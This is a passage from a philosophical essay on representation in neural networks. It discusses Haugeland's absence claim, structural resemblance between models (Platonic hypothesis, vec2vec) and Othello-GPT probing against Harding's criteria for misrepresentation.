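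In their terminology, something is absent if it gives the system no signal to rely on, as with tomorrow morning's coffee. It is abstract if its signals are too varied or irregular to respond to directly. For example, the Pope's belongings include a ring and a robe, but their appearance doesn't show that they have the same owner. To treat them alike, a creature seems to need something internal that groups them.

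Clark and Toribio also describe macaques that avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she is likely to come to its aid. They keep avoiding it long after the grooming has stopped, which is hard to explain without some inner record. Degenaar and Myin read Clark and Toribio as arguing that such tasks by their nature require representations. Facchin disagrees, and the passages he quotes support him. In them, Clark and Toribio allow that someone might one day explain such behaviour without representations, and say only that the robots don't show how.

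### Representing what is in front of us

Perception is an obvious difficulty for the absence claim, because we seem to represent the things we see. In *Intention (Doing Away with Mental Representation)*, Garfield discusses an example that Clark raised against Haugeland in 1997. Certain neurons in a rat's brain track which way its head is pointing. The head always points somewhere, and Clark describes the neurons' activity as always correlated with its direction. Haugeland's conditions therefore imply that these neurons don't represent the direction. Yet saying that they represent it helps scientists explain what other parts of the brain, such as those that control movement, get from them.

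Garfield agrees with Clark that the brain handles present and absent things in much the same way. But he also agrees with Haugeland that a representation must stand in for something absent, so he concludes that most states cognitive scientists call representations are not representations. We send photographs of children to relatives who live far away, but when the children are in the room we can see them. If seeing them required an inner image, something would have to see that image too, which would require another image, and so on without end.

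This regress arises only if something has to look at the inner state. The later layers of a network multiply an activation by their weights rather than looking at it, and the result may depend on whether the subject of the sentence was plural.

The carrot experiment supports Garfield's view that the two kinds of processing are alike, but it makes his conclusion less attractive. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model seems to represent planned words with the same features that are active when it reads those words. A defender of Haugeland can say that the "rabbit" feature is a representation because the model can use it for an absent word, and that it is still one when the word is in the text. It would be odd to call the feature a representation at the line break but not six words later. This defense doesn't cover the rat's neurons, though, if their activity really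 always matches the position of its head.

### Managing without stand-ins

Facchin disputes the absence claim differently, asking why a thing's absence should make an inner substitute necessary. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at an airport some 60 km from Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She has never visited the city, so she has no mental map of it, and no signal from the cathedral reaches her. She gets there by following signs, consulting metro maps and asking people. He argues that the environment usually provides the information we need about absent things, and that Clark and Toribio's challenge depends on assuming that it doesn't.

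Critics will ask how Benedetta understands the signs and chooses which to follow. Facchin replies that he is arguing only that the cathedral's absence is no reason to think there are representations in her head, not that there are none. He accepts that dreams, for example, are harder to explain this way, but he considers them exceptional.

Rhyming partly supports his view. The first line of the couplet stays in the model's input, so the model can look back at "grab it" whenever it needs the rhyme. Most of the models that Ma and Rui tested seem to work like this, and Gemma 2 2B apparently doesn't select the rhyme word until the last moment. Writing a couplet is a very clear case of a task that concerns something absent, yet many models do it without a stand-in for the rhyme word at the line break. Researchers have to intervene on a particular model's activations to find out whether it has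 one, because they can't infer this from the task.

The Dallas question is less favourable to Facchin. The prompt doesn't include the state Dallas is in, and the model has no other outside source, so the information has to come from its weights. A stand-in for Texas still isn't strictly necessary, because the weights could link "Dallas" directly to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses both a direct link like this and a route through Texas. The case for a stand-in depends on what happened when they swapped Texas for California.

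### Four kinds of absence

Something can exist but be missing from the input, like the cathedral when Benedetta is at the airport, or Texas in the Dallas question. It can still have helped cause the system's present state. For example, people in Texas wrote some of the text about Texas, and models learn from such text.

Tomorrow's coffee and the last word of an unwritten line don't exist yet, so they can't have caused anything. In the couplet, the "rabbit" state instead helps to cause the word. On a theory that a state represents whatever causes it, the feature can still represent the word "rabbit" in general, because earlier occurrences of the word shaped it in training. But the theory can't explain in the same way why the state at the line break is about the particular occurrence that hasn't been written yet.

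Other things never exist, such as the line ending "habit" when the model considers it but writes "rabbit", or Santa Claus. Suppose a model has a feature for Santa Claus, and let z be whether he is present. He never is, so knowing z tells us nothing about when the feature will be active. H(R|z) equals H(R), so the information I(R, z) is zero. The feature does carry information about stories, pictures and men in red suits, but these are not what a child means when asking whether Santa Claus is real.

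In the remaining kind of absence, something present gives a false signal. Examples are the cow at night and Haugeland's dog, which lunges at a wad of paper, perhaps mistaking it for a tennis ball. The target, the wad of paper, is in the room and only the tennis ball is missing, so such cases don't support the absence claim in the way planning and memory do.

### Absent now, or possibly absent

The absence claim has a strong version, which requires that the thing be absent now, and a weak version, which requires only that the state could be active without it. The table compares four states, assuming for the sake of argument that each has the content given.

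| State | Content | Absent when the state is active? | Could the state be active without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat's reading of 18° | The room is at 18° | Not if the reading is right | Yes, if a lamp warms the sensor |
| The horse detector | There is a horse | Only when it misfires | Yes |
| "Rabbit" at the line break | The line will end in "rabbit" | Yes | Yes, if the line ends differently |
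| A Santa Claus feature | Santa Claus | Yes | Yes, always |

The strong version, which requires the represented thing to be absent, includes the planned rhyme and Santa Claus but gives absurd results for the horse detector. If the absent thing must be a horse, the detector represents a horse only when it is wrong. If the target must be absent, the detector never represents anything, because its target is present whether it is a horse or a cow. Haugeland avoids both results by requiring only that the thing not be *reliably* present.

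The weak version includes all four, even the thermostat's reading, which many people would most like to exclude. Almost any physical state could occur without its usual cause. Even the rat's neurons would qualify, because an electrode could activate them while the rat's head pointed elsewhere. Restricting the claim to what could happen in normal operation would exclude the electrode and perhaps the lamp. But if "normal" means "as the part is supposed to work", the absence claim depends on a norm.

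A third version avoids this by requiring that the system itself be able to activate the state when the thing is absent, and to use it then. This is a causal condition, and Clark means roughly that the rat's neurons fail it when he says they can't be "decoupled". Claude meets it when the end of the first line leads it to activate "rabbit". The thermostat fails it because its reading occurs in the thing's absence only when a lamp or some other interference produces it.

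The thermostat's setting is harder to exclude. If someone turns the dial to 21° when the room is at 18°, the setting guides the heating towards a temperature that the room does not yet have, and the dial has a range of similar settings. One could exclude the setting by arguing that it stands for 21° only because people use it that way, but that argument relies on something other than absence, and an opponent could make it about much that goes on in a language model.

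The requirement also excludes much of perception, including a horse detector that can respond only to images. It seems to describe well what an animal or a network gains when it can remember, imagine or plan, but not representation in general. Someone who denies that the horse detector represents anything will find it hard to say what went wrong when it responded to the cow.

### When everything outside the text is absent

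A model that receives only text never encounters a horse, a city or a rabbit. If a thing is present only when the model encounters it directly, then everything outside the text is always absent, and even the strong version of the test can't distinguish between the model's states. Suppose one state merely responds to the letters of "Dallas" and the model uses another to work out where Dallas is. If we take both to be about the city, both would pass. The same would be true of a model that learns Othello from lists of moves and never sees the board.

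One response is to count something as present if the text carries information about it. That resembles Benedetta's situation, because a sign can tell her where the cathedral is just as well as seeing it could. On this standard, Dallas is present in the prompt and Texas is absent, since the prompt doesn't mention it. The word "keys" is present when the model chooses its verb, and the word "rabbit" is absent at the line break. The absence claim then distinguishes between states in a way that fits the experiments.

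The drawback is that the test now concerns what the text contains, so it no longer helps us decide whether a state is about the world. The Texas feature passes whether we take it to represent the state of Texas or the word "Texas", because neither is in the prompt. The hare raised the same problem for the "rabbit" feature. The absence claim was meant to answer the status question of what makes a state a representation, so it is perhaps unsurprising that it can't also answer the content question.

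Abstractness is an even weaker test of whether a state is a representation. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature that responds to words for "capital city" in several languages, though the words look very different. Many features in large models are probably abstract in this way. But Facchin cites the philosopher William Ramsey's example of the firing rate of a car's spark plugs, which also responds to varied inputs, including the positions of the pedals and the cruise control. Few people would say that the firing rate represents those inputs.

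### Mistakes, plans and suppositions

A state that is active when its target is absent, or when the target lacks what the state attributes to it, may be a mistake, a plan or a supposition. The horse detector's response to a cow is a mistake. The "rabbit" feature's activity at the line break is not, even though the line does not yet end in "rabbit". Someone who says "Suppose there were a horse in that field" also makes no mistake if the field is empty.

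The vehicle alone doesn't distinguish these cases, at least in the couplet, where the planned word seems to use the ordinary feature for that word. The cause doesn't distinguish them either, because something in the input set off the "rabbit" state, just as the cow set off the horse detector, and people can misremember things with nothing relevant in front of them. A network might have a second feature that is active only during planning, but that would make a difference only if the rest of the network responded to it, and then the response would be what distinguishes the cases.

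How the system uses the state is more helpful for telling whether it is a plan, a forecast or a supposition. A plan helps bring about what it concerns. A forecast doesn't, but the system revises it when things turn out otherwise. The system draws further conclusions from a supposition, but neither tries to make it true nor gives it up on finding that it is false.

Whether a language model's internal state is a forecast can depend on how people use the model. Suppose a model learning to predict human text reads the carrot line with its "rabbit" feature active at the line break, but the poet wrote "habit". The state was then a wrong forecast. When the model writes the second line itself, the same state makes "rabbit" more likely. If the model writes "habit" anyway, it has dropped one of two candidates, and it need not have represented anything false. The activation at the line break could be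 identical in both cases. They differ in whether the model's own output is added to its input, which depends on how people run the model.

The California experiment is more ambiguous. The intervention may have caused the model to misrepresent Dallas as a Californian city, or to compute what would follow if Dallas were in California. The answer "Sacramento" fits both descriptions. To choose between them, we would need to know what else the intervention changes, such as the model's answer when asked directly which state Dallas is in.

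We can distinguish plans from forecasts by how the system uses them, without any standard of correctness, much as we distinguished the thermostat from the predictor. But we need a further argument to say that the wrong forecast was an error and the abandoned plan was not. An opponent of the norm claim can point out that the model's later activations adjust to the word "habit" once it appears in the text. A defender of norms will reply that this correction can go wrong too, since the activations would also adjust to a misprint.

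## Different models with similar activations: what resemblance shows

A network's activations for many different inputs form a pattern that may mirror relations among things in the world, as a map does, even if no single activation resembles anything outside the network. If this structural correspondence can determine what the activations represent, their content may not depend on a standard of correctness.

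Much of the recent interest in these patterns comes from comparing networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and tasks, including image-only and text-only networks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows of the world outside. On this hypothesis, images and sentences are like the shadows, and larger models recover more of the reality that produces them.

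### Comparing two models

Researchers can compare two models by giving both the same items and measuring how similar each model's activations are for every pair of items. They can't compare the two models' activations directly, because one model's vector may have 500 numbers and the other's 5,000, and the numbers have no agreed order. The table of similarities for each model is called a kernel. A common way to fill it in is to multiply the model's activations for two items number by number and add up the results.

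Suppose an image model has the activations (1, 0) for a picture of a horse, (0.8, 0.6) for a cow and (0, 1) for a bus. A language model reading captions of the same pictures has the activations (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), in the same order. The similarity between the image model's activations for the horse and the cow is their dot product, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

| Pair | Image model | Language model |
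|---|---|---|
| Horse and cow | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cow and bus | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Horse and bus | 0 | 0 |

Huh and colleagues mainly measured whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in two models. For each item, they took the *k* most similar items in each model, counted how many were in both sets and divided by *k*, then averaged over all items. With *k* = 1, the example scores a perfect 1, because in both models the horse's nearest neighbour is the cow, the cow's is the horse and the bus's is the cow. The cow's similarity to the bus still differs between the models.

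Centred kernel alignment takes such differences into account. It adjusts each table so that every row and column averages zero, giving K₁ and K₂, then computes ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖). The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator scales it so that identical tables score 1. If we include each item's similarity of 1 with itself, the example scores about 0.97.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could do more tasks were more alike. They then used Wikipedia images and captions to compare vision models with language models, and found that better language models aligned more closely with vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, which means the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. This is still far above chance, because pairing captions with images at random would give about 10/1,023, or 0.01,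 for ten neighbours and 1,024 images. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### From similar activations to a shared reality

Huh and colleagues argue from shared similarities to a shared model of reality by imagining a simplified world of separate events. Each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or sentence. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant, log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))], which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance.

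If snow and sledges each appear in 10% of moments, and both appear in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would if they were independent (0.05/0.01 = 5). One network could learn this ratio from pictures and another from sentences, because in this world the images of snow and sledges occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the words.

The argument for the Platonic hypothesis depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that different kinds of models share structure, but calls the Platonic version unmotivated. It points out that this assumption makes the table of co-occurrences identical for every kind of sensor. The assumption also means that a horse and a cow at night could never produce the same picture, which removes much of the horse detector's trouble. Huh and colleagues acknowledge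 that real observations lose information, and that it's hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". When they gave language models more detailed captions, alignment with vision models improved.

### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can get higher similarity scores without having more in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons. First, larger models tend to have activation vectors with more dimensions, and the centred kernel alignment score of unrelated vectors grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Second, larger models tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances to score well by luck.

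To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions among the images, recorded the best score across layers, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold *t* that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. A raw score *s* then becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if it falls below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4, but 0.47 if it is 0.05.

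Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are near each other. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour.

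Later work disputes how local the agreement is. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links two models shared. This overlap remained after the correction and generally increased with model size, but it weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. However, such a network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the measure mostly repeats the local result.

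Shi and colleagues also argue that the correction may have removed the global trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, the corrected scores kept the original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge on all distances. The evidence for shared neighbours is stronger, though it depends on scale. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses in much larger sets of images unless the number of neighbours grows too. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the ten nearest items being much closer together in a larger set, which makes the test finer.

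*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". But it doubts that the models and their capacity alone explain the convergence, because activations also depend on the data researchers feed in.

### What alignment leaves open

Even perfect alignment wouldn't establish what the activations are about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that alignment shows that models organise information in similar ways, but not why a state has one content rather than another, or which states are errors. For example, two horse detectors that both fire at cows at night would align closely, and the disjunction problem would arise for both.

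Landau and Keren object less to the modest claim that models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data than to the further claim that this shared model reflects the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues encourage the further claim by comparing their hypothesis to the view that successful sciences converge on the truth.

A small example shows how much resemblance leaves undetermined. Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of 100 km: A in the northwest, B in the northeast, C in the southeast and D in the southwest. A network has four activation vectors, p = (−1, 1), q = (1, 1), r = (1, −1) and s = (−1, −1), which also form a square. Let two units in activation space correspond to 100 km. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the cities to the vectors, and the table shows four of them.

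| A, B, C, D matched to | A to B (really 100 km) | A to C (really 141 km) | Preserves every distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r, s | 100 km | 141 km | Yes |
| q, r, s, p (a quarter turn) | 100 km | 141 km | Yes |
| q, p, s, r (a mirror image) | 100 km | 141 km | Yes |
| p, r, q, s | 141 km | 100 km | No |

Eight matchings preserve every distance. A can go to any of the four vectors, C has to go to the opposite corner, and B and D can take the remaining two in either order, which gives 4 × 1 × 2 = 8. Opposite vectors stand for opposite cities in all eight, so the geometry does constrain the matching. But each vector stands for each city in two of the eight, so the geometry can't determine which city any vector represents.

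Kernel alignment avoids this problem because researchers specify in advance which image goes with which caption. Those pairings come from the people who wrote the captions, who were trying to describe the pictures correctly.

### Resemblance is symmetric and cheap

The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance, unlike representation, is symmetric. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles him as much as he resembles it, but he doesn't represent the portrait. Models with similar activations are a particularly clear case, since they may resemble each other closely without either representing the other.

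Defenders of structural correspondence can accept this and say that a structure represents only if a system uses it to deal with something else. A traveller uses a map to get around a city, not normally the other way round.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a different problem for Bertrand Russell's view that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world. If we can choose relations freely, any collection of things has every structure that its number of members allows. For instance, the last matching in the table doesn't preserve distance, but we could define the "quistance" between two cities as the distance between the vectors that this matching assigns to them. The matching would then preserve quistance, and we could define a similar relation for each of the 24 matchings.

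We need a reason to exclude invented relations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and the differences might happen to match some relation among things around us. The colour differences would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. This limits which relations inside the system count, without appealing to correctness, but it doesn't yet limit which relations outside it count.

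### Rich structures have few symmetries

A square is unusually symmetrical. If D were 30 km further west, 104 km from A and 130 km from C, and the activation vectors had the same new shape, only one of the 24 matchings would preserve every distance. A real map with thousands of places is far more irregular, so defenders of resemblance can say that the ambiguity comes from the toy example and that a rich enough structure fits its subject in only one way.

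This is a strong reply, and it allows for error. If a network's map of a thousand cities puts one slightly too far north, the best overall matching will still pair that point with the right city, so the map will misrepresent that city's position.

Some errors would disappear, though. Suppose the network has swapped the positions of two cities. The best matching will swap their labels too, so the map will count as perfect. Choosing the interpretation that fits best tends to explain away mistakes, as it does when we choose the best correlate of the horse detector. We could restore the error by appealing to causes, since the name of one city activates the point where the other belongs, but then resemblance alone would not determine what the map represents.

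Approximate correspondence also brings back some of the ambiguity. In the irregular arrangement, swapping A and C changes only two distances, by 26 km each. If the network's distances are off by that much, we may not be able to rule out the swapped matching. Even if only one matching with the cities fits, the network's distances could also match other things with the same layout, such as a scale model of the region.

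### Translating between models without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, provide some of the best evidence that real activations have few symmetries. They translated one model's embeddings (the vectors it produces for whole texts) into another model's without knowing which vectors came from the same text.

Their system, vec2vec, converts both models' embeddings into a shared space and back out. They trained it on a million texts for each model, with no overlap between the two sets. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the second network classifies as genuine. Vec2vec must also recover roughly the original vector after translating it into the other space and back, and preserve the similarities between texts.

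Jha and colleagues then tested whether each translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any other in a batch of 8,192. This was true for 82% to 100% of texts like those used in training, depending on the pair of models. When one of the models was CLIP, which learned partly from images, the range was 0% to 72%. For medical records it was 1% to 100%. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

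The method could help someone who steals a database of embeddings without the documents. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors revealed information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails. But the thief needs a second model that she can query with her own texts. She can then translate a stolen vector and find that it lies close to the one the second model gives to a text she supplied, such as an expense report. If she could query neither model, she could match their embeddings perfectly and still not know what any of them was about.

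An opponent of the norm claim can answer that this limits what the thief knows but not what the vectors represent, just as the codebreaker's message meant something before she read it. That is a fair answer to the interpretive reading of the norm claim, but it means the vectors' content must come from something other than the match. The texts that caused the vectors are an obvious candidate. If they are the source, a vector might be about the text of an expense report rather than anybody's expenses.

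### Maps of the world in language models

The same choice arises for the maps researchers have found inside language models. Williams describes work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who trained linear probes on the activations of the Llama 2 and Pythia models. When the text named a place or an event, the probes could estimate where it was or when it happened.

If a model learns only from text, its activations may mirror geography only because language does. Writers may tend to mention neighbouring cities together. If so, how often two cities' names appear together roughly tracks how close the cities are, and the model could rely on that pattern.

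For Williams, a structural correspondence gives states their content only if the system exploits it, which requires two things. First, the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among the states, which rules out relations among the colours of neurons. Second, the system's success at some task must depend on how close the correspondence is. Distances between activations in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, and the brain might even respond to the distances between its activations, but the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches food.

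As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed "China", it produced "Beijing". In 37% of cases the vector had no effect.

Evidence about success is harder to get. Chen and colleagues changed two language models' activations as the models processed the name of a city. When a change moved the coordinates that a probe read from the activation farther from the city's true location, the models became much worse at identifying the city's country. Moving the coordinates closer helped only slightly. The models therefore seem to use the directions that the probe reads.

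Williams has two reservations. These models learned only to predict text, so he thinks their success should depend on how probable their answers were, not whether they were true. His second reservation is that Chen and colleagues tested only the match with real geography. He suggests an experiment that would alter the internal map to match either the world or the statistics of words more closely, and compare the effects. The world and word statistics probably differ for some countries, since writers may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

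### Does success require a norm?

Suppose the network with four vectors gives directions between the cities. It subtracts the vector for the starting point from the vector for the destination, and writes "east" if the first number of the result is positive and "north" if the second is. Eight matchings preserve every distance, but only the one in the table's first row makes all the network's directions correct. Requiring the network to be right therefore selects that matching, which preserving distance alone could not do. On the mirror-image matching, the network would produce the same words from the same vectors, but they would send people east when they should go west.

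So Williams's condition does bring back a norm, in the sense that pumping blood is a norm for hearts. He takes it from the system's training, which strengthened the tendency to produce some outputs and weakened others. The word "success" marks a distinction the theory needs, because training also leaves behind tendencies that it never favoured, and a correspondence that explains only those would not count as representation. An opponent of norms can accept all the causal facts about training and object only to the word.

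Yetman would not require success for representation. A network that always gave mirror-image directions would still seem to represent the four cities, even if it had never sent anyone the right way, just as the map of Toronto still represents Toronto when held the wrong way round. Yetman can point to what activates each vector to show that the network represents these cities wrongly rather than some mirror-image region correctly. The word "A" activates one vector and the word "B" another, whether or not the directions are right.

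In this example, causes can replace success, which Williams uses to determine what an internal state represents. Causes are less helpful for deciding whether a vector represents a city or only the city's name, because in a model that reads only text, the name is always the nearer cause.

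## The board inside Othello-GPT: causal use and the possibility of error

Errors in a language model's map of the world are hard to identify because nobody can list everything the model might be tracking. Board games are easier because anyone can work out what is on every square from the moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves and then looked for the state of the board in its activations.

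Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. All trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore recolour discs placed many turns earlier, and the list of moves doesn't include these colour changes.

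### Finding the board

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. Li and colleagues gave it no rules and trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings.

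They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they misclassified in an untrained network. Two-layer probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. So the trained network's activations carried information about the board, though apparently not in a form that a linear probe could extract.

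To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted an activation in small steps until the probe classified one square differently, and repeated this at the following layers. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves and counted the mismatches. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. Over another 1,000 positions, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

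Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same trained network. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, whereas linear probes for black and white never did better than about 75%. They could also change how the network encoded a square just by adding a vector to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

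The choice of labels could matter so much because of how colour depends on whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then m × t, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network stores m and t separately. A linear probe can only compute am + bt + k and call anything above zero black. To classify black discs correctly on both players' turns, it needs a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which together give k > 0. To do the same for white discs, it needs a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which give k < 0. No linear probe can therefore classify colour correctly in all four cases, although one can easily read m.

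Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk projecting their own preconceptions onto a network. The categories "mine" and "yours" are more useful than black and white for a network that has to find legal moves for alternating players, even though black and white seem obvious to someone looking at a board.

### The board or the legal moves?

These interventions show that the network uses information about individual squares to choose its next move, but not that it relies on a complete model of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. Yet altering the internal board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the intervention. The researchers suggest that the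 network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, only some of which need the whole board.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how such models learn something new. They assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a model further on a small sample and looked at its answers for other games. If the model organises what it learns by boards, it should give the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and its answers for different boards should typically differ. The Othello models had only a weak tendency to do this. Instead, they generalised according to which next moves were legal.

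This matters because many discs have no effect on the next move. A corner disc may trap nothing at the moment, and could be either colour without changing which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues argue that when a probe could extract several such descriptions of a position from the activations, probing can't show which one the model uses.

More recently, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled examples. The models also learned similar features, but this could be because all seven learned the same shortcut. The findings are compatible in any case, because a network's activations may carry information about the whole board even if further training draws mainly on the part that determines the legal moves.

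### Harding's three criteria

We still need a test for when a network has got a square wrong. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) provides one. Harding, a philosopher, imagines that researchers have trained Google's language model BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and that it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." Someone suggests that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to misrepresent it.

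In her notation, a system S performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs s and a measure of how good each output S(s) is. The early layers turn s into an activation h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into the output. Z is the property in question, here part of speech. The true answer is p_Z(s), a probability distribution over the possible labels, which here gives "noun" a probability of 1. A probe g_Z takes the activation and produces its own distribution over the labels. h(D) is the set of activations for all the inputs in the task.

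Harding suggests that h(D) represents Z if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z.

She intends these as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, so she doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

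A probe that succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on establishes Information. For Use, Harding defines an *ablate* intervention, a change *a* to the activation that makes the probe less certain: H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s))). If the system uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model that has lost information about whether a subject is singular should be less certain whether to write "is" or "are". Confidently writing "was" instead would not fit the loss of that information.

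A *modify* intervention moves the probe's answer towards some chosen distribution q_Z(s). The condition is

D_KL(q_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(q_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(h(s))),

where D_KL measures how badly the second distribution approximates the first. A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention whose chosen distribution is the true one, p_Z(s). If moving BERT's activation towards "noun" makes it rate the sentence as more probably grammatical, then the original activation misrepresented "waltzes".

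Both kinds of test need two safeguards. First, the intervention should leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, because otherwise BERT's output might change for an unrelated reason. Second, the conditions should hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, since nobody knows exactly how those layers decode an activation. Harding suggests that in practice researchers can train several probes and treat them as a sample of these.

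### A misread square

Suppose that in a row running to the edge of the board, E2 is empty, F2 is white, G2 is black and H2 is white. Black is about to move, and E2 is a legal move only because it traps the disc on F2.

The linear probe's 99.6% accuracy is good evidence for Information. To test Use, we take a run in which the network correctly includes E2 among its moves. Say the probe gives F2 a 90% probability of being the opponent's, 8% of being the player's own and 2% of being empty, an entropy of 0.54 bits. An ablate intervention changes these to 45%, 45% and 10%, raising the entropy to 1.37 bits. If the network uses the information, E2 should become less probable, while the probabilities of moves that don't depend on F2 should hardly change.

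For Misrepresentation, we need a run in which the network leaves out E2. In this run, the probe gives F2 a 90% probability of being the player's own disc and only 8% of being the opponent's. Since F2 is certainly the opponent's, the divergence is −log₂ 0.08, or about 3.6 bits. A correct intervention raises the 8% to 93%, which reduces the divergence to about 0.1 bits. If the network then includes E2 among its moves, the activation had misrepresented F2.

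Li, Nanda and their colleagues instead used modify interventions with a deliberately false distribution, which show that researchers can cause the network to misrepresent a square. This meets Harding's criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible.

Her test for a particular error is less satisfactory, because it overlooks errors that do no harm. If no legal move depends on F2, correcting it can't improve the output. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the network wrongly has G2 as white and H2 as black. White discs on F2 and G2 with a black disc on H2 would still make E2 legal, so the network correctly predicts E2. If we correct only H2, the line has no black disc at the end and the network stops predicting E2, so its output gets worse even though its state is more accurate. Harding grants that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes a system perform worse, and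 a researcher can often avoid the problem by testing the square in positions where changing it alone changes which moves are legal. Still, an error can't simply be defined as a state whose correction improves the output on that occasion.

### Errors of the network and errors of the probe

When a probe disagrees with the board about F2, the probe may be at fault. In Nanda and colleagues' results, at the layer where both kinds of probe did best, the two-layer probe for black and white misclassified about 1.3% of squares, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" about 0.4%. Both probes read the same trained network, so its activations did carry the state of most of the squares it seemed to have wrong, and the older two-layer probe had failed to extract it.

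We can often locate the error by comparing the probe's answer with the network's moves.

| Probe's answer for F2 | Does the network include E2? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own (wrong) | No | The network has F2 wrong, if correcting it restores E2 |
| Player's own (wrong) | Yes | The probe is wrong, or the network found E2 without using F2 |
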